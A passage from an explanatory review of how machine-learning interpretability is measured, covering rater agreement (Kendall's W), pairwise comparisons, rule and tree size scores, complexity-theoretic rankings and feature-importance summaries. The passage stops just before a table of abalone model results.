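A middling average rating can come from a panel that agrees or from one that is split down the middle. When each rater puts the same models in order, the usual measure of agreement is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, or W. It is 1 if every rater gives the same order, and 0 if the raters' differences cancel out so completely that every model ends up with the same total. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, gives the formula:

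W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average.

Suppose three experts rank a linear model, a tree, a forest and a network, in that order, as (1, 2, 3, 4), (1, 3, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 3, 4). The models' rank totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12, which average 7.5. The squared differences from that average are 12.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 20.25, so their sum, S, is 35. Kendall's W is then (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) = 420/540, or 0.78.

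A W of 0.78 is less impressive than it looks. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, points out that random rankings by m raters have an average W of 1/m rather than zero. With three raters, that is 0.33. Three people ordering four models at random would reach 0.78 or more in 31 of 576 cases, or about 5% of the time. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of raters is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which here is 0.67.

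Readers cannot calculate W for the twenty experts behind the Composite Interpretability score, because Atrey and colleagues publish only average ratings. Individual ratings would require a correction for ties, because each expert had only five possible scores for six models and must have given at least two models the same score on each criterion.

A high W would not show that the panel was right, either. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), which works through an example of W with a panel of neural networks, warns that W measures how much raters agree, not whether what they agree on is of any interest. Herm and colleagues found that published rankings of model families largely agreed with each other. Those rankings would have had a high W, yet the medical students disagreed with them. Experts' judgments are not really independent if they learned the same ranking from the same textbooks.

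Recent studies of agreement have mostly looked at explanations of parts of neural networks rather than whole models, and their results vary widely. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people gave yes-or-no labels to explanations of a language model's components and agreed 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.49. These figures imply that people labelling at random, with the same share of yeses, would have agreed about 62% of the time.

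*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports much worse agreement. Nine people rated the output of an interpretability system on comprehensibility and six other qualities. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, averaged 0.02, where 0 means no better than chance. The paper attributes this to experts and novices using the scale differently, and notes that 78% of ratings were within one point of each other. But two people choosing at random among the same three neighbouring scores would also be within one point 78% of the time, and would match exactly 33% of the time, close to the actual rate of 32%. The within-one-point figure is therefore not evidence that the ratings were better than random, though they may have been. Computing W would be a better check, because it would still show agreement between a harsh rater and a lenient one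 who put things in the same order.

People agree more when a question has a right answer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), two people looked at examples for each of 40 features inside a language model and tried to spot the one that did not belong. The correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.87, although each feature had only three to five trials.

Raters who disagree about individual items can still produce a useful ranking. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of how raters classify language models' reasoning errors, notes that two raters can disagree about which items deserve a label and still have similar overall rates. Averaging also removes some noise. Among the nine raters above, the reliability of comprehensibility ratings, roughly the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the things rated, was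 0.05 for a single rater and 0.30 for the average of all nine. The standard formula gives about 0.49 for the average of twenty such raters, which is still not very good. Atrey and colleagues' panel probably agreed much better than this, because VADER and BERT are very different and therefore easier to rank.

### Ratings or comparisons

Some disagreement comes from the rating scale. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) emphasises that people have personal rating scales. One expert might use the full range from 1 to 5 while another never goes below 3, so the first has more influence on the differences between the models' average ratings. Asking experts which of two models is easier to understand avoids this problem because they don't have to choose a number.

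The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ, and assumes that

P(a rater prefers i to j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

If a tree has a strength of 1.1 and a network has 0, raters should prefer the tree about 75% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices, then ranks the models by strength.

The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, which is manageable, but Atrey and colleagues' 26 combinations make 325. Raters don't have to see every pair, though. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five people compared texts that argue against a claim. No two people judged the same pair, and each saw a given text only two or three times. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's 170 choices per condition, then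 computed W across the resulting rankings. Agreement was significantly better than chance in eight of nine conditions. A panel judging interpretability could use the same method.

Bradley-Terry assumes that each model has a fixed position on a single scale. If raters prefer a tree for checking one decision and a linear model for an audit, it will average these preferences into a ranking that suits neither purpose, so the question has to specify the task. Comparisons also don't record absolute ratings. The decision tree had the highest median on the heart data and tied for the highest on the brain scans, but its median fell from 6 to 4. Pairwise choices could place it near the top both times without showing that students found it much less clear on the scans.

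## Measuring a model's size and structure

Everyone who counts a decision tree's nodes will get the same number, even though experts may disagree about how interpretable the tree is. The difficulty with structural measures is choosing what to count.

### Counting parts

For a linear model, researchers usually count the non-zero coefficients (weights), because a feature with a weight of zero drops out of the sum. For a tree, they count the nodes (both questions and leaves) or measure the depth. For a set of if-then rules, they count the rules and the conditions in each rule.

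Training often leaves a coefficient tiny instead of exactly zero, so when Billa and colleagues count nonzero coefficients, they treat anything smaller than 10⁻⁶ as zero. But a coefficient's size depends on the feature's units. A weight of 0.000002 per euro of income is above this cut-off, while the same weight expressed per eurocent, 0.00000002, is below it, although the two models make identical predictions. Billa and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by putting numerical features on a common scale before training. Tree measures can also conflict, since a tree of depth six may have as few as 13 nodes or as many as 127.

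Counting coefficients or nodes works reasonably well for comparing models within a family. Billa and colleagues compared ordinary linear regression with lasso, a version that pushes coefficients towards zero during training. Lasso kept fewer coefficients, and its accuracy was not significantly different. They also compared standard decision trees with GOSDT, a method that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees had fewer nodes and were almost as accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train. Two trees have the same form, so it is fairly safe to assume that the smaller one is easier to read.

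Models of the same family and size can still differ in how hard they are to understand. Polynomial regression adds squares and products of features to a linear model, and a term like income × debt is harder to think about than income alone. Billa and colleagues consider polynomial models less transparent both for this reason and because they have more terms.

Different model families have no common unit of size, so comparing their counts doesn't show which model is easier to use or understand. Suppose one credit model is linear with eight coefficients, and another is a balanced tree with fifteen nodes. To get a prediction from the linear model by hand, a loan officer does eight multiplications and adds up the results. With the tree, the officer answers three yes/no questions and can ignore eleven of the nodes. But the linear model may be easier to understand as a whole, because an extra €1,000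 of income has the same effect on every applicant's score, whereas the tree might use income on only one branch.

This is why Billa and colleagues don't put the two on one scale. Their benchmark also includes the k-nearest-neighbours method, which predicts from the most similar past examples and has no coefficients or nodes to count. The runtime operation count, the number of steps behind one prediction, provides a common unit, but only for the task of working out a prediction.

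### Scoring sets of rules

Trees and rule sets can be measured in the same unit, because any tree can be rewritten as rules. Each path from the top question to a leaf becomes one rule, with the answers along the path as its conditions. Margot and Luta (2021), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, define a rule's length as its number of conditions and add up the lengths of all the rules. This total can differ between trees with the same number of nodes. A balanced tree with fifteen nodes becomes eight rules of length three, for a total of 24, while a lopsided one, where every question has a leaf on at least one side, has a total of 35.

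Their full score has three parts:

score = α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity

The weights add up to 1, and Margot and Luta set each to one third. The parts are:

predictivity = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

stability = 2 × (rules in both sets) / (rules in first set + rules in second set)

simplicity = (smallest total length among the models compared) / (this model's total length)

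The baseline for predictivity always predicts the average or the most common class. For stability, Margot and Luta train the algorithm on two separate samples and check how many rules the two resulting models share. If one model has five rules, the other has seven, and three appear in both, stability is 6/12, or 0.5, because each shared rule is counted once in each model. Two samples would almost never produce the same threshold for a continuous feature, so Margot and Luta first sort the thresholds into bins. "Income above €30,412" and "income above €30,388" can then count as the same condition.

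They scored five algorithms on six regression datasets. The table gives their averages for one dataset, on computer hardware performance. The last column is a recalculation without predictivity that gives the other two parts equal weight.

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Score | Without predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Node Harvest | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
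| Covering Algorithm | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Regression tree | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

SIRUS, which keeps rules that recur across many trees, came first on all six datasets. The Covering Algorithm was the simplest on four of them but never came first, largely because its stability was never above 0.26. Whether it is fair to penalize instability this way depends on the user. A bank that retrains its model every month would find it tiresome to learn new rules each time, but someone who has to read one fixed set of rules gains nothing from knowing that another sample would have produced the same set. Stability is a property of the training algorithm, so it indicates little about how hard a particular fitted model is to understand.

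Another problem is that the simplicity term, like the Composite Interpretability score, depends on which other models are in the comparison. If two models have total lengths of 10 and 20, their simplicities are 1 and 0.5, which puts them 0.17 apart in the overall score. Adding a third model with a total length of 1 cuts their simplicities to 0.1 and 0.05, and the gap shrinks to 0.02. A small difference in accuracy could then reverse the order of the first two models.

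Margot and Luta's simplicity measure gives a hundred rules of length one the same score as one rule of length a hundred, which they acknowledge is debatable. Most people would probably find the hundred short rules easier to check one at a time but harder to remember. They also point out that their stability measure compares only the wording of rules. If a dataset contains the same feature under two names, two rules can have identical effects and still count as different.

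Their conclusion about classification does not match their results. They call RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, the simplest and most interpretable of three methods. But the CART decision tree is simpler and scores higher than RIPPER on wine quality (0.71 to 0.59) and forest cover (0.79 to 0.53). RIPPER scores higher only on recognising accents (0.77 to 0.63).

### Letting the user set the thresholds

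Gauriat, Pencolé and colleagues (2024), in *On a Method to Measure Supervised Multiclass Model’s Interpretability*, leave more of the judgement to whoever will use the model. They work on industrial maintenance, where an operator has to decide when to replace a worn part. Their method keeps a rule for a class only if it meets two conditions:

- The rule correctly covers at least a share τ of the examples in that class.
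- At most a share ε of the examples it covers belong to other classes.

A model passes for a class if at most P such non-overlapping rules correctly cover at least a share T of the class. It passes overall if it passes for every class. The decision maker chooses all four numbers.

Their example is a decision tree that judges the condition of spindles, the rotating shafts in machine tools, from their vibrations. Engineers at a Bosch plant ran five spindles on a test bench and collected 4,720 recordings, each described by its strength at 409 frequencies. Experts sorted the recordings into five classes, from new (1) to failing (5). The tree has six questions and seven leaves:

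| Class | Recordings in class | Conditions in rule | Correctly covered | Share of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 3 | 793 | 100% |
| 2 | 791 | 2 | 791 | 100% |
| 3 | 798 | 3 | 770 | 96.5% |
| 3 | 798 | 3 | 28 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 778 | 4 | 778 | 100% |
| 5 | 1,560 | 2 | 1,542 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 1,560 | 4 | 18 | 1.2% |

None of these rules covers a recording from the wrong class. The rule for class 2, for instance, requires a strength of at most 186.224 at 3,800 Hz and one above 277.893 at 175 Hz. An operator can take this to mean that the spindle is no longer new but has not reached class 3, so it can stay in use.

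Suppose the decision maker wants one rule per class (P = 1), with no errors (ε = 0), and requires each rule to cover at least 80% of its class (τ = 80%). The tree passes if T is 96% but fails if T is 98%, because no single rule covers that much of class 3. Full coverage requires two rules for classes 3 and 5, and τ has to drop to about 1% to admit the rule that covers only 18 recordings. Gauriat and colleagues distrust such narrow rules because they may reflect quirks of the training data, and suspect that the whole tree fits its small dataset too closely.

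The result is a pass or a fail at particular settings, so it gives only a partial ranking. If one model passes with one rule per class and 90% coverage, and another needs three rules but covers 99%, neither ranks higher until someone decides whether fewer rules or greater coverage matters more. Making that decision openly seems more honest than hiding it in a set of weights.

A more serious problem is that none of the four numbers limits the length of a rule. A rule with 409 conditions could pass as easily as one with two, even though Gauriat and colleagues say that using fewer features makes a model more interpretable. This matters when they extend the method to a neural additive model, which uses a small neural network to draw a curve for each feature and adds up the results. They propose a rule that assigns an input to a class if the curves for that class have the highest total. One such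 rule covers everything the model puts in the class, so an accurate model could pass with P = 1 however many features it has. They recognise that the rule uses every feature and suggest looking for shorter ones, but a model can pass without them.

### Whether accuracy belongs in the score

Margot and Luta include accuracy because they think it gives people confidence that the model is truthful. Including accuracy also helps keep a model that ignores every feature and always predicts the average from ranking first just because it is about as simple as a model can be.

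But a person can understand an inaccurate model. Gauriat and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, yet their error threshold contradicts it, because they compare rules with the experts' labels instead of the model's own predictions. They imagine cutting the spindle tree short, so that one two-condition rule assigns 1,566 recordings to class 4. Only 778 of them belong there, an error rate of about 50%, and they conclude that the model has low interpretability for class 4. However, an operator could easily follow this rule despite its errors.

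Comparing each rule with the model's predictions would fix this. The error rate in this example would fall to zero, and the threshold would test whether the rules describe the model faithfully. That test would be useful for rules extracted from a neural network, because they may only approximate the network.

Including accuracy in the score also changes Margot and Luta's rankings. On the hardware data, Node Harvest narrowly beats the Covering Algorithm, although its rules are roughly twenty times as long in total. Without predictivity, the order reverses. Removing predictivity leaves SIRUS first and RuleFit last on all six datasets, but changes the order of the algorithms in between on four of them. A score that includes accuracy also can't be used to test whether accurate models are less interpretable, because accuracy would be part of both quantities being compared. It is better to report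 accuracy separately and let the user weigh it against interpretability.

### Cognitive chunks

One reason to expect size to matter is that people can only hold so much in mind at once. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, build a score on this idea. They start from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven pieces of information at a time, give or take two. They call these pieces cognitive chunks, and their formula is:

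score = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

Nᵢ is the number of chunks that go into the model, Nₒ is the number of chunks in the explanation the user sees, and I is interaction strength. Each weight is one third by default, and a higher score is better.

They applied it to models that predict mortgage bankruptcy. One version used 30 original features. Another used seven that match the "five Cs" lenders traditionally consider: character, capital, capacity, collateral and cycle. A third combined these seven into five new features, one for each C. The last column below shows the recalculated portion of each score that comes from the two chunk terms.

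| Features | Chunks in | Chunks shown | Interaction strength | Score | Part from chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 | 0.556 | 0.170 | 0.022 |
| Selected | 7 | 7 | 0.523 | 0.254 | 0.095 |
| Combined | 7 | 5 | 0.525 | 0.272 | 0.114 |

The order is plausible, but the formula does not fit the psychology behind it very well. If people can handle about seven chunks, cutting the inputs from 30 to 7 should help a lot, and cutting them from 2 to 1 should hardly matter. In the formula, the first cut adds 0.037 to the score and the second adds 0.167, with no abrupt change at seven. Even for the combined features, more than half of the score comes from interaction strength, so the score only partly measures size.

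In practice, Islam and colleagues count features and call them chunks. But what a person can treat as a single piece of information depends on what they already know. An experienced lender may think of "capacity" as one thing, while a newcomer would have to learn that it is a weighted sum of other features. The formula also has no term for the form of the model, so if a random forest and a linear model use the same seven features and show them to the user in the same way, their scores could differ only because of interaction strength. Islam and colleagues left testing the score on people for future work.

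### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Barceló and colleagues rank models by how much work a computer needs to answer questions about them, which gives coefficients and nodes a common unit. They consider models with yes/no features and a yes/no output, and ask three main questions about them.

Suppose a model gives an applicant 4 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for a clean payment record and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant with all four scores 10 points, so the model approves the loan.

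- **Smallest change:** how few features would have to change to flip the output? Without the job, the applicant still has 6 points. Without the job and the savings, only 3 remain, so the answer is two.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the output, whatever the other features are? The job and the savings give 7 points, which is enough, and no single feature is.
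- **Counting completions:** if we know only some of the features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? Given a steady job, six of the eight combinations of the other features reach 6 points.

This model is a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. For any perceptron, a computer can quickly answer the smallest-change and smallest-reason questions by sorting the features by contribution and taking the largest first. There is no known method for counting that is similarly fast when the weights can be arbitrary numbers. With 60 unknown features, there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

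For decision trees, counting is easy because a computer can add up the totals from the leaves to the top, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard. The answers along an applicant's path always form a sufficient reason, but a shorter one may exist, because other paths can lead to the same output.

Barceló and colleagues prove their results for free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge again. They compare these with perceptrons and with multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary neural networks:

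| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can solve them. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still and would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one, and are probably the hardest of the three.

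Decision diagrams therefore rank above neural networks on all three questions. Perceptrons rank above neural networks on two and tie on counting. Even on counting, perceptrons have some advantages over neural networks, because counting becomes easy if their weights are small whole numbers, and a computer can always approximate the count efficiently. Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons rank higher overall, because they tie on the smallest change, perceptrons rank higher on the smallest reason, and diagrams rank higher on counting.

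The same approach can separate shallow networks from deep ones, but only roughly. Under a further unproved assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. Their theorem does not establish whether the question is harder for networks with 12 layers than for those with 6.

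The ranking relies on P ≠ NP and similar conjectures. A related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains how OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 by finding a faster algorithm. The algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't change this ranking.

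Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal notion correlates with folk wisdom about which models are interpretable, and do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. The match with folk wisdom is only weak evidence that the ranking reflects what people understand, because the folk wisdom may be wrong. The medical students in Herm and colleagues' study disagreed with much of it.

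There are also more direct reasons to doubt that what is hard for a computer is hard for a person. These results describe how the work grows in the worst case as models get larger, so they don't apply to any particular fitted model. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron with 10,000 features almost instantly, but nobody will understand an answer that lists 3,000 features.

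The ranking can also depend on whether the question is about one prediction or the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares finding a small set of features that determines one prediction with finding a set that does so for every input. In trees and neural networks, the set for one prediction is harder to find than the set for every input, while in linear models the reverse is true. The ranking is still incomplete. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews work on questions such as finding the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, and reports that their difficulty is unknown for many combinations of model and explanation.

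### Ensembles and additive models

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. Finding the smallest change takes polynomial time for one tree but is NP-complete for an ensemble of trees such as a random forest. This agrees with the usual view that a forest is much harder to interpret than a tree.

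Reducing the number of trees helps, but making them smaller does not, because the problem remains hard even if every tree has a small fixed size. With a fixed number of trees, finding the smallest change and counting both take polynomial time, since a computer can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with ten leaves each have 1,000 combinations, while a hundred such trees have 10¹⁰⁰. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This is sensible for computing explanations, but a person might find three trees with a thousand leaves each just as unreadable as a hundred small ones.

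Linear models lose their advantage much sooner. The smallest-change question is already NP-complete for an ensemble of two. Roughly, this is because one model can output yes only when a weighted sum is at least some target, and the other only when it is at most that target. Both output yes only if the sum equals the target, and finding features that achieve this is a well-known NP-complete problem. This is probably the clearest case where the computational ranking conflicts with common sense, since a loan officer who can follow one credit score with six weights could surely follow two.

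Additive models give each feature its own curve and add up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds that, despite their reputation for being interpretable, they are computationally interpretable only in some cases. The table shows the paper's results for the smallest change, alongside earlier results for non-additive models.

| Model | Features with a few possible values | Continuous features |
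|---|---|---|
| Additive, with smooth spline curves | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Additive, with curves from neural networks or boosted trees | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles | NP-complete | NP-complete |

To find the smallest change, a computer needs the highest and lowest points of each curve. If a feature has only five possible values, the computer can try them all. If the feature is continuous, the computer can calculate a spline's extremes from its formula, but a neural network's curve may have too many bends to search. Grouping incomes into ten brackets could therefore make an additive network much easier to explain, though the grouping would discard some detail. Even with continuous features, additive networks keep some advantage over ordinary ones when the task is to find the smallest sufficient reason.

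The type of curve should matter less to people. Someone looking at a plot of predicted risk against income can't tell whether a spline or a neural network produced it, and can read off the highest and lowest points either way.

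## Measuring how a model uses its features

Most functional measures concern how a model uses its features. The idea is that a model is easier to understand if it relies on few features and each has a simple effect that does not depend on the others.

### Turning importances into one number

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's average error from shuffling one feature's values among the examples. If shuffling income makes a credit model much less accurate, the model depends heavily on income. Hooker and Mentch point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that the method takes little computation and works with any model, which helps explain its popularity.

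Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide up a single prediction instead. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time and recording how far each one moves the expected prediction. The answer depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give the formula:

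φⱼ = Σ (|W|! (p − |W| − 1)! / p!) × (f(W ∪ {j}) − f(W))

Here p is the number of features, the sum runs over every set W of features that leaves out feature j, and f(W) is the average prediction when only the features in W are known.

In the earlier credit model, a steady job earns 20 points, and savings earn 10 more only alongside a job. Half of applicants have a job, half have savings, and the two are unrelated, so the average score is 12.5. An applicant with both scores 30, and the Shapley values divide the 17.5-point difference between the two features. Revealing the job first raises the expected score by 12.5, and the savings then add 5. Revealing the savings first raises it by 2.5, and the job then adds 15. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 13.75 for the job and 3.75 for the savings. To measure a feature's overall importance, researchers often average its absolute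 Shapley values over all applicants, which here gives 12.5 for the job and 2.5 for savings.

One way to turn such a list into a single number is to divide each importance by the total, so that they become shares, and calculate the effective number of features:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of feature i. The part in brackets is the entropy, which is higher when importance is spread more evenly. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses entropy to measure the complexity of explanations for individual predictions. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into an effective number of features. Shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, so the effective number is 2.2, while ten equal shares give an effective number of 10.

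Feature use can also be summarized by the smallest proportion of features that accounts for a chosen share of the total importance, as in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023). If that share is 80%, the first model needs two of its three features (0.67) and the second needs eight of ten (0.8). The two scores are fairly close, although eight features are a lot more to think about than two. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) proposes effective complexity, the smallest number of features that keeps the model's loss within a tolerance. This measure accounts for interactions between features, but someone has to choose the tolerance.

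None of these summaries measures how hard the features are to think about. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match people's idea of complexity. A feature with 1% of the total importance barely changes the effective number, but a loan officer may need as long to learn what it means as to learn what income means.

### Why the number is unstable

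The effective number of features depends on the importance measure. For the credit model above, the Shapley importances give 1.6. If the model predicts perfectly, its permutation importances under squared error are 325 for the job and 25 for savings, which give 1.3. Squaring exaggerates the larger effect, so the model seems to rely more on one feature.

Correlated features cause more trouble. Suppose the main feature in the model with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is this year's income. If the bank adds last year's income, which is nearly the same, a retrained model might split the 0.7 evenly between them. The effective number would rise from 2.2 to 3.6, although the model is barely harder to understand.

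The split depends on the type of model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) finds that lasso gives all the importance to one of the two features, while random forests split it almost evenly. For gradient boosting, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the larger and smaller importance, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one income feature would have about 5.3 times the importance of the other, and the effective number would be 3.0. Lasso, gradient boosting and random forest models with nearly the same information could therefore score 2.2, 3.0 and 3.6 respectively. Part of this difference is real, because the lasso model ignores a feature, but someone who thinks of the two incomes as one thing would barely notice it.

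Which feature ranks higher can also change each time someone trains the model. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they give a computer-checked proof that this is unavoidable when features are correlated. Suppose one training run produces a model that depends more on income, and another produces an equally good model that depends more on debt. A ranking that is faithful to the models must put income first for one and debt first for the other, so it can't be stable. The ranking can be stable without misrepresenting either model only if it calls income and debt tied, which makes it incomplete.

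If two features exactly swap shares, the effective number stays the same, because entropy ignores which feature has which share. In that respect, the number is steadier than the ranking of features. But a bank could get 2.2 for two models that rely mainly on different features, and it couldn't tell this from the score.

Averaging feature importances over several models makes rankings more stable. With at least 25 models, Caraker and colleagues find that the order of two features reverses less than 1% of the time. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) combines the models first and then computes the importances, which also makes rankings more stable across different splits of the data. However, both results describe a group of models, so they don't provide the score a bank needs if it plans to use only one of them.

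Shuffling also creates impossible examples. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model includes both pregnancy and gender, shuffling pregnancy means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contained no such men, so the model's predictions for them mean little. Hooker and Mentch tested this on data from a known linear formula with ten features, the first two of which had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked these two above three others with the same weight in the formula, and often above one with a larger weight. In linear models, it ranked them correctly.

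*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but restricts the shuffling to realistic combinations. The true importance of each correlated feature then falls from 0.167 to 0.033, because either one can mostly replace the other. Recalculating the effective number with the paper's figures gives 8.0 when the features are unrelated and 6.9 when the first two are correlated. The formula is the same in both cases, so the score depends on the data as well as the model.

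The errors can be very large. On a dataset of Boston house prices, Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features. With free shuffling, the top feature was the share of land zoned for large plots. Its importance was about 220, more than twice the variance of the house prices. With restricted shuffling, its importance was 0.72. Shapley values had similar problems. For a house worth $8,800, which the model valued at $6,000, the property tax rate got a Shapley value of $448,000. A random forest was much less affected.

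*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that Shapley values restricted to realistic combinations can contradict the unrestricted ones when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses this year's income and ignores last year's, and the two are always identical. The unrestricted version gives all the importance to this year's income, so the effective number is 1. The restricted version gives half to each, because knowing last year's income is as good as knowing this year's, so the effective number is 2. The unrestricted version is better for learning what the model computes, and the restricted version is better for learning what information its predictions reflect.

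### When methods disagree about one model

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods for explaining individual predictions, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and a version of SHAP. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. On a network that classifies news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position among the top 11 less than 10% of the time.

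The methods sometimes agreed more closely. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two other methods, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, so importance scores may be least reliable for the models that people most need help understanding.

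Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved the disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more. That would make the scores more consistent, though methods can agree and still be wrong.

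These results are about individual predictions, and some of the disagreement may cancel out when researchers average over a whole dataset. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares a new method's overall feature importances with those from several versions of SHAP and reports rank correlations of at least 0.76.

Even if different methods agreed perfectly on the order of the features, they could still give different effective numbers, because the effective number depends on the sizes of the importances. For example, shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 2.2, while shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give 2.9. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said that sizes from different methods are not directly comparable, so a ranking based on the effective number should at least use the same method for every model.

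### Main effects and interactions

A list of importance scores can also hide how features work together. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example with two formulas. In the first, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the features are unrelated. In the second, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains 50% of the variation in the outcome, and the two together explain all of it. Importance scores based on these percentages are therefore the same for both formulas, as is the effective number, 2. Yet in the second formula, even the best sum of separate effects leaves about 26% of the variation unexplained.

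Molnar and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring interactions separately. They split a model's prediction into parts:

prediction = average prediction + separate effect of each feature + interactions

They estimate each feature's separate (main) effect with a method called accumulated local effects. It divides the feature's range into intervals. For each example in an interval, it computes how much the prediction changes between the interval's two ends while the other features stay the same. It then averages these changes within each interval and adds the averages from left to right to produce a curve. Each example's value changes only within its interval, so the method mostly avoids impossible cases such as pregnant men. They count whatever the curves leave unexplained as interaction.

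Molnar and colleagues then compute three measures, all of which are lower for simpler models.

**Number of features used.** For each feature, the algorithm draws a sample of examples and replaces the feature's value with a different one from the data. If any prediction changes, the feature counts as used. The sample has to be large enough to catch features that rarely affect a prediction. For decision trees on the Boston data, the count was off by 0.28 features on average with 10 examples and by 0.02 with 50, and it was always right with 500. Unlike the effective number, this measure counts a feature with a tiny effect as a whole feature.

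**Interaction strength** is the squared error from replacing the model with its average plus its main effects, divided by the total squared variation of its predictions. For the model with a job and savings, the main effects add or subtract 12.5 points for the job and 2.5 for savings. They predict 27.5, 22.5, 2.5 and −2.5 for the four kinds of applicant, whose actual scores are 30, 20, 0 and 0. Each prediction is off by 2.5, so the interaction strength is 6.25/168.75, or about 0.04. It is hard to tell whether a given value is high. Herbinger and colleagues make the same criticism of the H-statistic, an older measure of how strongly one feature interacts with all the others.

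To compute **main effect complexity**, the algorithm fits a straight line to each feature's curve and adds more segments until they explain at least 95% of the curve's variation. It then makes segments flat wherever the fit stays good enough. The feature's complexity is the number of segments, plus the number that slope, minus one. A single sloping line scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a staircase with four flat steps scores 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. The model's score is the average over its features, weighted toward those with larger effects.

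The table shows the results for seven models that predict the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from eight features such as length and weight. The error is the mean squared error.

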